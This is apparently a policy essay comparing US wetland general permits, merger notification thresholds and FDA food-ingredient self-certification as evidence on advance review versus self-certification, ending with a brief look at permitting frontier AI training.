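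In an earlier study, Highfield and Brody found that permits inside Florida's 100-year floodplains, the land with a 1% chance of flooding in any year, significantly increased the reported cost of flood damage, even after accounting for physical and economic differences between places. Brody and colleagues found that about 39% of the Texas permits and 48% of the Florida permits were in such floodplains.

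Permits also mark where people are building. Roofs and roads shed water faster than open ground, whether or not they replace a wetland, and new houses add property that a flood can damage. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it, so part of the measured effect may come from development in general. The findings still matter to regulators because people downstream bear the combined effects of projects that were each approved as having minimal impact.

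### Losses that need no permit

The US Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that the 48 contiguous states lost an average of 290,000 acres of wetland a year from 1974 through 1983, and had a net loss of about 58,500 acres a year from 1986 to 1997. All the Corps' recorded permits together affected about 37,400 acres in 1997, though this figure is not exactly comparable to the national estimates.

The permit figure and the national figure measure different things, so they don't show that permits caused about two-thirds of the loss. The permit figure includes streams and lakes, and it counts every affected acre before mitigation. The national figure is the loss after subtracting gains from restoration, which can be large. In 1999 the Corps expected Department of Agriculture programmes to add 125,000 to 150,000 acres of wetland a year, and other federal programmes to add 40,000 to 60,000. With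 gains on that scale, the country's wetland area could grow while builders kept filling wetlands under general permits.

Some losses also fall outside the permit system, including those from exempt farm work and some digging. In the late 1990s federal courts struck down a rule that had let the Corps regulate excavation when the only material returned to the water was what fell back incidentally. A landowner who dug carefully could then deepen or drain a wetland without a Section 404 permit, so even a strict general permit would not have applied.

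Highfield cites an estimate that the Texas coast lost 210,600 acres of wetland between the mid-1950s and the early 1990s, to farming and increasingly to urban development. For more than half of that time, the permit programme either did not exist or did not cover headwaters and isolated waters.

A national survey can record that a marsh has become a car park, but not whether the builder used a nationwide permit, relied on an exemption or broke the law. Separating these causes would require matching wetland losses to permit files, and lawful projects that nobody reported have no file. Researchers therefore cannot determine from the data what share of the national loss general permits caused. The data do show that general permits affected a substantial area in the 1990s and that the true area was larger than the recorded one.

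### Do size limits make builders fill less?

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers argues that its limits prevent losses that these figures cannot measure. It calls the shorter wait for a nationwide permit "a substantial incentive" to do less damage. As evidence that projects are small, the Corps reports that 74% of its 2023 fill verifications were for less than a tenth of an acre.

Builders have a real incentive, since a delay of more than six months can cost a developer a great deal in interest and lost sales. But the 74% does not measure how many builders responded to that incentive. Many projects, such as a driveway over a ditch or a culvert under a road, would be small anyway. In the mid-1990s, when builders could fill up to 10 acres under permit 26, about 82% of its recorded uses already affected an acre or less.

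A size limit also raises the share of small projects under a general permit, even if no developer changes a plan. Suppose that out of 100 projects, 50 would fill less than a tenth of an acre, 20 would fill between a tenth and a half, and 30 would fill more. Without a limit, half the projects are in the smallest group. If a half-acre limit sends the 30 largest to individual review, the smallest group becomes 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%.

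The figure is also a poor guide to acreage. If the smallest 74% of projects averaged 0.05 acres of loss and the other 26% averaged 0.25 acres, the larger projects would cause almost two-thirds of the total loss. EWG found the same lopsided pattern in permit 26, at a larger scale.

Forecasts from 1996 differed widely on how builders would respond to lower limits. If EWG's size figures held for all 13,837 recorded uses, about 900 projects a year were above the new limit of 3 acres. The Corps forecast only about 500 more individual permits a year, which implies that it expected many of the other builders to shrink their projects. According to Copeland, industry sources thought 1,000 was more accurate, which would mean that hardly any builders would shrink their projects. Many letters to the Corps predicted that lower limits would backfire, because a builder who had trimmed a project to stay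 under an old limit might be unable to meet the new one, and would then apply for an individual permit for the full fill.

A direct test of whether builders shrink their plans to fit the half-acre limit would compare the number of projects just under it with the number just above it, including those with individual permits. If they do, there should be many just under the limit and few just above it. A cluster under the limit would still need checking on the ground, since builders could also produce one by splitting a project, postponing a phase or understating the acreage.

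Figures from Oregon suggest that general permits authorized less wetland loss after permit 26 ended. The Army Corps of Engineers reported that its Portland district, which covers Oregon, authorized damage to about 8.2 acres of wetland under nationwide permits in 2001, excluding restoration work. EWG had projected about 130 acres a year for Oregon at 1995 rates. Its projection included streams and other waters, and its averages were probably too high, so the new limits do not explain the whole difference. But they did exclude from general permits most fills of the size that had caused 40% of permit 26's acreage. A builder who wanted to fill several acres of headwater wetland generally had to apply for an individual permit.

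## Did large, harmful projects pass through general permits?

Yes, and in both of the best-documented cases the Corps knew about the projects in advance. Pipeline companies used permit 12 to lay oil lines hundreds of miles long, and coal companies used permit 21 to bury Appalachian streams under mining waste. Neither permit capped a project's total damage, because permit 12 treated each stream crossing as a separate project and permit 21 had no size limit until 2012.

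### Why one pipeline counts as thousands of projects

Permit 12 lets a builder destroy up to half an acre of wetland or other water for each "single and complete project". For a shopping centre, the project is the whole development. The builder cannot split it into phases to stay under the limit unless each phase has "independent utility", meaning the builder would construct it even without the others.

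For a pipeline, road or other "linear" project, each crossing at a "separate and distant" location counts separately. Channels of one braided river count together, as do the arms of one large wetland. *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Bostick*, a December 2013 ruling on an oil pipeline by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, quotes the full definition, which sets no minimum distance between crossings.

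The Corps has a practical reason for the rule. A crossing is useless without the rest of the line, so every pipeline would need individual review under an independent utility test, even one that did almost no damage. The Corps also argues that small fills in distant streams often fall in different watersheds, so their effects do not combine. When the Corps renewed the permit in 2012, EPA objected that a builder could use it many times on one line, and wanted the independent utility test to cover linear projects too. The Corps replied that the definition dated from 1991 and that its districts still assessed each line's cumulative effects.

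The Gulf Coast Pipeline, the subject of the Oklahoma case, runs about 485 miles from Cushing, Oklahoma, to the Texas coast. The environmental groups that sued counted 2,227 water crossings, and the appeals court put the number at over 2,000. If each of the 2,227 crossings had destroyed the full half acre allowed, the total would have been 1,113.5 acres, or about 1.7 square miles. Only the district engineers' judgement about cumulative harm could have stopped a project of that size.

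The Corps counted less than an acre of loss for the whole pipeline. The trial court put the figure at 0.68 acre, and the Tenth Circuit put it at 0.63 on appeal in *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Bostick* (2015). The larger figure works out to about 13 square feet per crossing. The Corps does not count ground that the builder restores, and pipeline companies usually refill the trench after laying the pipe.

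The Corps also does not count a change from one type of wetland to another as a loss. The groups said that the pipeline would turn more than ten acres of forested wetland into scrub, about fifteen times the area that the Corps recorded as lost. The Corps still considers a wetland cleared of trees to be a wetland, although a district may require compensation for the functions it loses. The trial judge accepted this view. The half-acre limit therefore largely leaves out one of the pipeline's larger effects on wetlands.

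### What the pipeline notices revealed

The builder, TransCanada, had first planned a longer line, Keystone XL, from Alberta to Texas. Because that line would have crossed the border, it needed approval through the State Department, a process that Biber and Ruhl use as an example of case-by-case permitting. President Barack Obama denied that approval in January 2012. The next month, TransCanada announced that it would build the southern part separately. This part crossed no border, so it didn't need the approval. The company asked three Corps districts to confirm that permit 12 covered the water crossings.

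The notices gave each crossing's location, type of water, construction method and expected damage. Fort Worth staff made the company justify how it had divided up the crossings, and they received revised maps and tables. Corps officials visited many sites, consulted the other districts and discussed whether to treat some crossings as one. All three districts confirmed the project in June and July 2012.

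The Corps also applied the half-acre threshold for consulting other agencies to each crossing separately, so those agencies had no such view. It said it saw no need to consult them on these lines. The public had no right to comment on the project either.

The notices also dealt with construction in water, so they did not have to cover the risk of an oil spill or the effects on dry land. The State Department had discussed spills in its study of the longer Keystone XL, and another federal agency regulates pipeline safety. But no agency prepared a separate environmental review of the southern line. The trial judge could not tell how many miles of the line lay in water because neither side had supplied the figure.

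The Sierra Club and two regional environmental groups sued over the Gulf Coast Pipeline on 29 June 2012, four days after the first Corps district confirmed the project under permit 12. Doug Hayes, a Sierra Club lawyer, told DeSmogBlog (2013) that the Corps was "artificially dividing up these massive pipelines" to avoid environmental review. The D.C. Circuit (2015) heard a similar challenge to Enbridge's Flanagan South pipeline, whose nearly two thousand crossings the Corps had also confirmed under permit 12.

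### Valley fills under permit 21

The damage from coal mining was much easier to see. In mountaintop mining, a company removes the top of a mountain to reach the coal beneath and dumps most of the broken rock into nearby valleys, burying the streams there. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Corps allowed this under permit 21 for many years in several Appalachian states. A federal environmental impact statement completed in 2005 estimated that valley fills buried about 724 miles of the region's streams between 1985 and 2001. That figure covers all valley fills, so permit 21's share is smaller.

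Companies had to notify the Corps before using permit 21, and from 2002 they also had to wait for explicit approval. A mine in the mid-2000s therefore could not go ahead just because the Corps had not replied, though a road can after 45 days. The Corps still approved valley fills. Notice and approval did little to keep out large projects because the permit set no maximum size and the Corps counted promised mitigation when it judged whether the harm was minimal.

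Environmental groups fought permit 21 in court for years, arguing that nobody can compensate for a buried stream. The mining industry answered that surface mining in Appalachia would be unprofitable if companies could not use the valleys, and that the permit let companies respond quickly to changing conditions.

In 2009 the Corps itself proposed to suspend the permit in Appalachia. It had concluded that individual permits were a better way to evaluate the mines' effects, particularly their cumulative effects, because other agencies and the public would be more involved. The suspension took effect in 2010. In 2012 the Corps barred valley fills under permit 21 everywhere, and limited each use to half an acre and 300 feet of stream bed. (It dropped the 300-foot rule in 2021.)

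With the limits in place, the Corps expected only seven uses of the permit a year by 2016, affecting 1.3 acres in total. At 300 feet per use, burying 724 miles of stream would take about 12,700 uses. Coal mining continued under two other general permits, one for underground mines and one for re-mining old coal sites. The Corps expected these to cover 18 projects a year and affect 55 acres, about three acres per project. It defends the re-mining permit because new mining can clean up pollution left by an old mine.

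Large mines could still apply for individual permits, but these did not guarantee a wider review. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and nearby states, upheld individual permits for valley fills. It agreed that the Corps could limit its environmental study to the filling of streams, without covering the rest of the mine.

### How the courts have ruled

The groups lost their case against the Gulf Coast Pipeline at every stage. In August 2012 the trial court refused to halt construction. TransCanada had already spent more than $500 million, and each day of delay would have cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Bostick* (2013), the Tenth Circuit upheld that refusal because the company's losses outweighed the environmental harm. It did not decide whether the Corps had followed the law. Judge William Martínez dissented, saying there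 were "no specific findings" to show that the pipeline as a whole would do minimal cumulative harm (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013).

Oil was already flowing when the appeals court ruled on the legal questions in May 2015. The court held that the Corps could apply the half-acre limit to each crossing. It also held that the Corps could make a general finding of minimal harm when it issues a permit and leave part of the assessment to the district staff who review notices. Finally, it held that the Corps did not need a new environmental study to confirm that a project fits the permit.

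The court required little evidence that the districts had considered the line as a whole. The districts' confirmation letters contained no cumulative analysis. Their internal memoranda imposed conditions and stated that the harm would be minimal "individual and cumulative", but the staff had used outdated templates that cited the wrong section of the conditions. The judges thought the memoranda and the exchanges between districts were enough.

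The groups lost their argument about oil spills because nobody had raised it when the Corps invited comments on the permit. The requirement to raise objections at that stage is particularly hard for critics of a general permit to meet. According to the groups, TransCanada decided to split Keystone XL only after the comment period had closed, so opponents would have had to object to a pipeline that did not yet exist as a separate project.

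Judge Carolyn McHugh agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. She pointed out that the Clean Water Act test is about water, whereas the National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to consider every foreseeable effect of its decision. The Corps had itself written in 2012 that a project's effects on water could be minimal even when its wider effects were not. She thought the Corps could make its task easier by issuing narrower permits for particular industries. In 2021 the Corps did something similar when it limited permit 12 to oil and gas pipelines and moved power lines and water pipes to new permits.

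Gerrish attributes that change to the Corps's defeat in court. In April 2020 a federal judge in Montana struck down permit 12 because the Corps had not consulted the wildlife agencies about endangered species before issuing it. A month later the judge largely upheld that ruling, according to the Sierra Club's *Federal Court Upholds Ruling Blocking Construction of Keystone XL* (2020). In July the Supreme Court let other projects use the permit during the appeal but kept the block on Keystone XL.

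Challengers have won other cases too, several of which the Oklahoma ruling discusses.

| Court and year | Permit | Winner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona trial court, 1999 | Three nationwide permits | Challengers | The Corps left the cumulative analysis to its regional offices, which never did it |
| Fourth Circuit, 2005 | Permit 21 | Corps | A finding of minimal harm is a forecast, and later checks on projects can support it |
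| Wyoming trial court, 2005 | A regional permit for gas drilling | Challengers | The Corps considered cumulative harm to wetlands but not to anything else |
| Sixth Circuit, 2013 | Permit 21, 2007 version | Challengers | The Corps ignored the continuing effects of earlier permits |
| Tenth Circuit, 2015 | Permit 12 | Corps | The limit can apply crossing by crossing, and districts can do part of the assessment |
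| Montana trial court, 2020 | Permit 12 | Challengers | The Corps did not consult on endangered species |

Courts generally accept that an agency cannot predict every use of a general permit. They have been less tolerant when the Corps skipped a required step or relied on a later analysis that never took place. The Corps also won cases partly because judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The older rulings stand, but a judge hearing a new dispute would have to decide independently what the Clean Water Act means.

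### Does a full list of crossings solve the problem?

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers renewed permit 12 in January 2026 and kept the crossing-by-crossing rule. It denies that the rule lets builders split up projects to escape review. A notice for a linear project must list every crossing, including those that would not need notice on their own, so the district can consider them together and, if necessary, require an individual permit.

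The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objects in its statement *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that a pipeline can still cross hundreds of water bodies under a permit meant for projects that do minimal harm.

The list is a safeguard because it lets officials add up small losses, which they could not do if each crossing were reported separately or not at all. But the total has no fixed limit, so an engineer who reads the list must still decide how much loss is too much.

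The Corps' national forecasts for permit 12 show how much the harm it judges minimal can vary. In 2012 it expected about 7,900 uses a year, affecting 400 acres, with 480 acres of compensation. Its 2016 proposal expected 13,950 uses affecting 1,775 acres, with 296 acres of compensation. The Corps considered the harm minimal both times, although the expected damage had more than quadrupled and the expected compensation had fallen. Some of the increase may come from counting more unreported uses, since the 2012 forecast relied on reported ones.

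A list of crossings also leaves out harm that arises only from the project as a whole. Officials can add up the wetland destroyed at each crossing, but the chance of a major oil spill depends on the length of the line, what it carries and how the company runs it. An engineer could assess all 2,227 crossings correctly and learn almost nothing about that risk. A rule that assesses AI training one run at a time could miss risks in the same way if a developer spreads its work over several runs.

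The weakness of Permit 21 was instead that it lacked a limit that officials had to apply. The Corps could see each valley fill, and the harm from even one was significant, but officials kept approving the mines until the Corps decided that the category itself was wrong. Better notices would have helped little.

### Why EPA has never vetoed a general permit

EPA could in theory have intervened. Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act lets it prohibit the use of "any defined area" as a disposal site if the fill would have an unacceptable effect on water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. Gerrish counts thirteen times that EPA has started this process, none of them against a general permit.

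The wording is one obstacle to vetoing a nationwide permit. An individual permit names the place where the builder will put the fill, but a nationwide permit names no place, so it is unclear what area EPA would be vetoing. Gerrish replies that the area could be all the waters the permit covers, or just those where EPA expects unacceptable harm. Gerrish cites Bristol Bay in Alaska as a precedent, because EPA proposed restrictions on a huge mine there before the company had applied for a permit, but that proposal concerned one identifiable mineral deposit. No court has decided whether the veto power extends to a whole category of work across the country.

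EPA would also need evidence. The Corps can issue a general permit only after finding that the harm is minimal, so EPA would have to find damage the Corps had missed or argue that even minimal damage is unacceptable in a particular place. The argument about place is plausible, because a small fill in a salmon stream can matter more than a large one in a concrete channel. Finding missed damage is difficult when a permit requires no notice, since neither agency has a record of the projects.

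The consequences of a veto may be the greatest deterrent to using one. Builders used the earlier, broader version of permit 12 about 14,000 times a year, while the Corps issued only about 3,000 individual permits in 2017. Even if many builders could switch to another general permit, a national veto could overwhelm the Corps with applications and delay thousands of harmless projects to stop a few damaging ones.

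Gerrish therefore proposes a narrower use of the power, building on a 1980 idea from the law professor Michael Blumm. Under this approach, which EPA has never tried, the agency would list especially valuable wetlands and announce in advance that some or all general permits do not apply there. It could also veto any permit that fails to require notice for work in those places. Builders would know the boundaries before they made plans, and the Corps could keep using general permits elsewhere.

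## Does advance review catch more than self-certification?

Advance review catches more than self-certification in American merger control, the field with the cleanest test. In 2001 Congress raised the size above which companies must tell the government about a merger before completing it. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers almost stopped, and competitors began to buy one another more often. Wetland permitting doesn't allow a similar comparison, because the Army Corps changed its size limits and notice thresholds at the same time and has no record of projects that builders never reported. Permit files do show how officials handle the applications they receive.

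### Refusals and withdrawals

In December 2020 Florida took over the wetland permit programme from the Corps in many of its waters. By June 2023 the state had received over 8,100 applications, according to the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *State 404 Program Annual Report*. It had issued 430 individual permits and denied 130 applications. Applicants had withdrawn more than 3,000, many of them because of concerns the department had raised.

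The 8,100 applications seem to include general permits as well as individual ones, so Florida's refusal rate for individual permits depends on how many of the 130 denials were for individual permits. If all of them were, the state refused nearly a quarter of the individual applications it decided. If the denials were spread evenly across all applications, it refused fewer than 2%.

Withdrawals were far more common than denials, at about 37% of applications, but they are harder to interpret. A builder may withdraw because staff said the project would fail, and then abandon it or return with a smaller one. Another may withdraw because the paperwork is incomplete or the site turns out not to need a permit. The department doesn't separate these cases, and it had an interest in crediting its own reviewers. So review stopped or changed at most about 37% of projects through withdrawals.

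These results are hard to compare with the Corps' own record in Florida. According to *Fast Facts on Florida’s 404 Program*, a fact sheet defending the state's programme, the federal data Florida received before the handover left out denials, withdrawals and the number of applications.

Other agencies also reviewed Florida's applications in advance. According to the fact sheet, the state sent more than 6,000 applications to federal and state wildlife agencies, which officially commented on more than 760 of them, about one in eight. EPA, which supervised the programme, sent 40 objection letters in three years and later withdrew 31 of them. It took over only three applications from the state.

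There is less evidence on the roughly 25,000 notices and voluntary requests that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reviews each year under nationwide permits. The Corps says that districts "often" add conditions and may require an individual permit, but it gives no figures for either. The added conditions are probably the main benefit of review, since they can protect a stream without stopping the project.

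It is also unclear how many notices are approved by default after 45 days without an answer. The 55-day average includes projects that must wait for a written answer, so there could be thousands of default approvals or very few.

Review also catches only what officials are allowed and willing to refuse. The Corps had advance notice of the Gulf Coast Pipeline and the Appalachian valley fills, and it approved both.

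### What review costs

| | Notified general permit | Standard individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, fiscal year 2024 | 55 days | 253 days |
| Cost of applying | $5,289 to $17,631 | $21,157 to $42,314 |

The Corps took its cost figures from a 2001 study and adjusted them for inflation to recent dollars. They still reflect the paperwork, surveys and consultants' fees of that time, and rule changes since then may have made applications more or less expensive.

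The gap in time also overstates the effect of review. Projects that need individual permits are larger and do more harm, so they would take longer under any procedure. The 253 days are calendar days and include time when officials are waiting for the applicant, other agencies or public comments.

Even so, individual review for everyone would be expensive. If all 25,000 filings a year had needed individual permits, the Corps' figures imply that applicants would have spent about $400 million to $620 million more each year. That is too high as a forecast, because many of the projects are small and some builders would have redesigned or dropped theirs. But it leaves out the costs of delay and of extra Corps staff.

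### Florida's miscalculated workload

Before the handover, the Corps told Florida to expect 750 to 1,000 applications a year. The state received 3,881 in the first year.

The department hired and trained more staff. It also stopped telling landowners whether a property contained federally protected waters unless they had a project in mind or applied for a separate state ruling on the wetland's boundaries. This saved staff time, but it may also have increased the number of permit applications, since applying was one of the remaining ways to get an answer.

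Florida's method of drawing wetland boundaries may have added more filings. The state treated every wetland it identified under its own rules as federally protected unless the applicant clearly showed otherwise, so a builder who was unsure had a reason to file.

The department partly caught up, closing 8% more applications than it received over two years, according to the fact sheet. But more than 1,000 were still pending on 15 February 2024, when a federal judge at least temporarily took away the state's power to issue the permits because he disagreed with how the programme protected endangered species. The pending projects included Everglades restoration, road and bridge repairs, a school and an emergency medical centre. When a regulator that must approve projects in advance falls behind, harmless and even beneficial projects wait along with the harmful ones.

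The Florida case shows that a forecast based on one regulator's experience can fail badly when another regulator takes over with slightly different rules. It doesn't show that the reviews became careless under pressure, because the inspections and denials might look the same whether staff read each file closely or skimmed it.

### Mergers that no longer needed notice

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger and deal with any government challenge afterward. Some merged quickly and quietly, in what lawyers called midnight mergers, and combined their operations so thoroughly that courts struggled to separate them. The government spent 17 years contesting one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival, and the case went to the Supreme Court seven times.

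Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the merger may proceed, as with the Corps' pre-construction notification. Small mergers can also be illegal, but the agencies have to find those themselves.

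The 2001 amendment raised the main threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. Filings fell from nearly 5,000 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal year 2002. But companies were also merging less as the economy slowed, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop the new threshold caused.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used data from 1994 to 2011 to separate the effect of ending the notice requirement from that of a slowdown. He compared mergers worth more than $50 million, which always needed notice, with smaller ones, which needed it only before 2001. Within each group, he then compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers. A slowdown should affect both kinds of merger, but only companies buying a competitor should respond strongly to the removal of antitrust review, because others have little reason to fear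 it.

After the US exempted more small mergers from advance notice, notifications fell by 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers dropped almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other exempt mergers. Among larger mergers that still required notice, those between competitors did not rise relative to others. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the next ten years.

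A count of refusals would have missed this effect. The agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the amendment and 9 a year afterwards, out of thousands. If the threat of review stops companies from proposing harmful mergers, the agencies never have to block them. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that officials approve almost anything, or that applicants don't submit proposals they expect to be refused. Wollmann could distinguish between these explanations, which isn't possible with Florida's figures, because he observed what companies did once the threat was gone.

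Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the method is solid and that the higher threshold increased mergers, but disputes that the extra mergers did harm. Wollmann identified competitors by industry codes, which are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so some of the "competitors" may never have competed. Stapp cites a review of cartel cases in which 16 of the 19 industries that seemed to match a market well were at least ten times too large. Wollmann wrote that his results did not show whether the higher threshold did more harm than good, since it also saved companies and officials time.

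### The dialysis clinics

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis answers much of this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use nearby clinics, and the relevant market is a town or part of a city. Two clinics worth a few million dollars each can be the only choices there. The government sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality, which researchers can measure by whether patients survive.

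Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, studied about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. For each of the 4,000, he estimated how much it would concentrate the local market and checked whether the FTC had made the buyer give up the clinic.

The FTC rarely intervened in reported acquisitions that would barely change the market, but it intervened in close to 90% of those that would make the market highly concentrated. It intervened in almost none of the exempt acquisitions, even when the buyer gained a local monopoly. All else equal, exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

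After the exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Health at these clinics had been stable beforehand, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

Wollmann then modelled what would have happened if companies had been required to report every acquisition. He estimates benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from lives saved, and added government costs of $10 million. He assumes that the FTC would have policed small acquisitions as effectively as large ones, and he leaves out companies' filing costs, which would have to be very large to reverse the result.

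Unlike most regulators, the dialysis reviewers could judge much of a merger's danger from one number, the change in local concentration, which they could calculate in advance. The FTC could also let a merger proceed on the condition that the buyer sold particular clinics, rather than approve or refuse it outright.

### How companies avoid filing

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just under the merger threshold. They conclude in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) that companies can shape deals to avoid scrutiny, and that this harms competition.

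Companies also disclosed less once they no longer had to file. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* examined more than 123,000 mergers, about 60% of which had no published price. After 2001, the number of mergers without a published price grew by nearly 50% relative to those with one. Announcing the terms of an exempt merger can draw the attention of antitrust officials, as lawyers warn their clients.

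For some of these deals, Wollmann could infer the price from the buyer's accounts. Most of those were worth between about $10 million and $100 million, so many would have needed notice under the original rules. He calculates that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the consolidation. The exemption also removed much of the evidence of its effects, as with unreported wetland fills.

Companies can avoid a merger filing by changing a deal's form as well as its price. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia about its agreement with Groq, which designs AI chips. Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, but did not buy the company. The parties apparently filed no merger notice, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026).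 Merger rules prohibit structuring a deal to avoid filing, and the senators suggested that Nvidia had done so.

Governments have recently expanded merger notification requirements. Australia made notification compulsory in 2026. Washington State adopted a broad notification requirement, followed by California and Colorado. The FTC also required companies to file more information. A Texas court struck down that rule, but the Trump administration's FTC defended it and appealed.

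### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

American food law has relied on self-certification for much longer. Since 1958, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to approve a new food additive before anyone sells it. But a substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for its intended use does not count as an additive. Makers decide whether their ingredient qualifies, and for nearly 70 years they have been able to sell it without telling the FDA, as PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reported. They must apply the same safety standard that the FDA applies to additives, a "reasonable certainty of no harm".

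Makers may notify the FDA voluntarily, and the agency has counted these notices since 1998. Its impact analysis of a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), reports 1,309 notices up to March 2025, of which the agency had finished with 1,215.

| Outcome of a finished notice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| Maker asked FDA to stop its evaluation | 231 | 19% |
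| FDA found the evidence insufficient | 23 | 2% |

As in Florida, applicants withdrew far more often than officials refused. But a withdrawal meant less here because notice was voluntary. A maker could withdraw its notice and still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion.

The FDA does not know how many food ingredients companies have declared safe without notifying it. A 2011 study, based on industry interviews and public records, put the number at about 1,000, and the agency now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000. At the midpoint, companies have notified the FDA of only about 40% of the ingredients they declared safe themselves. A trade association's expert panel judged another 1,740 flavourings safe.

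Ingredients that nobody reported could be riskier than the reported ones if makers with weak evidence avoid the FDA, or safer if makers consider a notice unnecessary for familiar substances. The FDA assumes the two groups are alike, which may be the only workable assumption but has little evidence behind it. The agency says it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after people have been harmed, and it lacks the data to put a dollar value on the benefits of compulsory notice.

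Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made ending self-certification a priority, and in March 2025 he told the FDA to explore a rule. On 10 August 2026 the agency announced a proposed rule that would require makers to notify it of most ingredients they declare safe, including many already on sale. The FDA is taking comments until 9 December 2026.

The proposal would require notice but not approval. A company could start selling an ingredient once it had a notice on file and keep selling it during the review, according to *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (GRAS means "generally recognized as safe"). The FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete, then generally respond within 180 days, with two possible 90-day extensions. In October, FDA officials stressed that the change would keep the exemption from approval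 (Sherman 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

The FDA had long argued that compulsory notices would consume too many resources and that it could act against unsafe ingredients after they went on sale. By the agency's own estimates, reviewing notices for new ingredients now seems manageable. It expects about 99 extra notices a year, each needing about 63 hours of review, which would cost it $1.9 million a year in total.

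The FDA's legal power to require notices is less certain. In 2016 the agency wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so. It now relies on powers it believes the food law implies, and Beveridge & Diamond's lawyers expect opponents to contest this. The food case shows how little a regulator knows after decades without compulsory notice, but it cannot yet show what such notice would change because no final rule exists.

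### When nobody has time to read the notices

The FDA's plan for ingredients already on sale shows what a regulator can do with notices it cannot read closely. For one year, makers could send a short filing that names the ingredient, describes its use and proves it was already on the market, without including the full safety case at first. The FDA expects about 6,740 of these filings, partly because several companies may report the same ingredient. It would publish them in a list without reviewing the ingredients' safety.

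Checking and posting the filings alone would cost the FDA about $23 million. Fully reviewing each of the roughly 3,740 ingredients would cost about $65 million at the agency's rates, more than it expects to spend in 30 years on the extra notices for new ingredients. The agency would face this backlog because it waited, whereas a duty that starts while an activity is still rare leaves no old cases to work through.

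Filings are useful even if officials don't read them when they arrive. If an ingredient makes people ill, officials can look up who sells it and for what use. They can also choose filings to examine and demand the full evidence. Other people can read the filings too. Florida published its permit files online, often within a day, and let residents subscribe to alerts about new applications in their area, so neighbours and environmental groups could notice problems that an overworked official had missed.

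Notice can also deter harmful conduct even when officials don't read every filing closely. The FTC and the Department of Justice investigated 169 of the 1,637 mergers that companies reported in 2020, or about one in ten, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). Companies still had reason to avoid the worst mergers, because they could expect officials to pick those. If officials had chosen filings at random, a harmful merger would have had about a 90% chance of escaping investigation.

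Reviewers need a cheap way to pick out the worst cases, and whether they have one depends on the subject. Wollmann's model implies that reviewing the roughly 2,000 exempt clinic purchases would have cost the government about $5,000 each, partly because companies would not have proposed many of the harmful ones if review had been required. The FDA's figures imply that a single review of a food ingredient costs over $17,000, because a simple measure of the ingredient's size or use does not reveal its toxicity. Wetland officials can use acreage as a quick but rough guide.

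The effect of an unread notice also depends on how the law treats an agency's silence. Under the FDA's proposal, posting a filing does not mean that the agency agrees with it, and officials could demand more at any time. Under the Corps' 45-day rule, a project is authorized if the Corps does not respond in time. The Corps then has a record of the project but has made no decision about it, and the builder is as free to proceed as under a non-reporting permit.

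## Does the wetland record apply to frontier AI training?

Experience with wetland permits can help an AI regulator only if training runs resemble wetland fills in the ways that matter to a permit system. Biber and Ruhl base a default rule on their two main criteria, the harm an activity can do and how much cases differ.

| | Cases much alike | Cases very different |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of harm | General permits | Something in between |
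| High risk of harm | Something in between | Specific permits |

Individual review is more useful when cases differ and the worst are very bad, because an official may be able to stop the worst or change their terms. An official learns little from studying one more application when every case does about the same small harm. By this rule, general permits suit driveways and boat ramps but should never have covered the Appalachian valley fills.

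Nobody seems to have published an application of this rule to AI, so the comparison here is an argument rather than an established finding. In the nearest work, Carpenter (2024), a political scientist at Harvard, asked whether governments could approve frontier models as they approve drugs. He found several poor fits, including the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about the harms. TheZvi's *RTFB* summarizes a bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill resembles Biber and Ruhl's spectrum. It would place no restrictions on systems of low concern, require monthly checks for new abilities in those of medium concern, and require permits for those of high concern, with a fast track for some.

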